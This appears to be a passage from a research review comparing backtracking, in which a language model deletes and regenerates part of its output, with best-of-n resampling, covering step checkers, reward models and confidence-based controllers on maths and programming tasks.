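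Most of the gain appears without any deletion, when the method is a form of best-of-n in which the model filters and ranks its own answers. A round of deletion adds 1 to 4 points but also draws more samples. If each shortened text gets N new continuations, N = 8 with deletion uses at most about as many samples as N = 32 without it. In that comparison, deletion scores 3 points lower with the smaller model and 1 point higher with the larger one.

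Further rounds added little because the new continuations were too similar. The reward model did worse with 32 answers than with 8, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that it scores too highly. Wu and colleagues object that self-backtracking mainly copies the search procedure behind the training data and depends on sampling that takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on correct solutions that its own search had found. After one round of this training, a single greedy answer was almost as accurate as the search, so the model could get much of the benefit without going back at test time.

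### Which tasks and checkers favour going back?

Going back is most clearly better than sampling again on long tasks where each step depends on the earlier ones and a second attempt can turn out differently. On short tasks, or when the model often gets a whole answer right, sampling again is simpler and usually at least as good.

Evidence from larger models is mixed and mostly concerns revision without deletion. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared independent attempts with successive attempts in the same context. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, a majority vote over independent attempts did better for all three models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one long reasoning attempt with eight short ones on programming tasks. On one benchmark, the short attempts were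 almost as accurate and took less than half the time. On another, the long attempt was faster and 1.3 points more accurate.

Best-of-n suits tasks whose final answers are easy to check, such as programs with good tests or mathematics problems where independent solutions agree on one number. Going back has the advantage when only partial work is easy to check.

A step checker should rarely miss errors and should catch them early. It should also judge whether the text so far can still lead to a good answer, not just whether the last step is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a search that kept choosing correct steps in a proof but never reached the main argument. In another example, a poorly suited checker led to a wrong answer that a plain majority vote would have avoided. Tran and colleagues add that the checker should suit the model generating the text. Many checkers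 learn from a stronger model's continuations, so they may approve a start that the weaker model cannot finish.

A model's own confidence can be used to check its output with little extra computation. Molnár and Tajti (2026), in *Local Backtracking Mechanisms in Generative Modelling*, trained a small controller that deletes recent tokens and rolls back the cache, using signals such as confidence without reading the text. With the controller, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 15.8 per cent of programming problems, up from 13.4 per cent, and generation was about 15 per cent slower. Writing a second complete answer would have roughly doubled the computation and still required a way to choose between the two. However, confidence cannot reveal errors the model is sure about, and models often miss their own mistakes.

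A reset keeps none of the earlier text, so the reset token's advantage over repeated sampling must have come from the model detecting harm and from training that made it safer.
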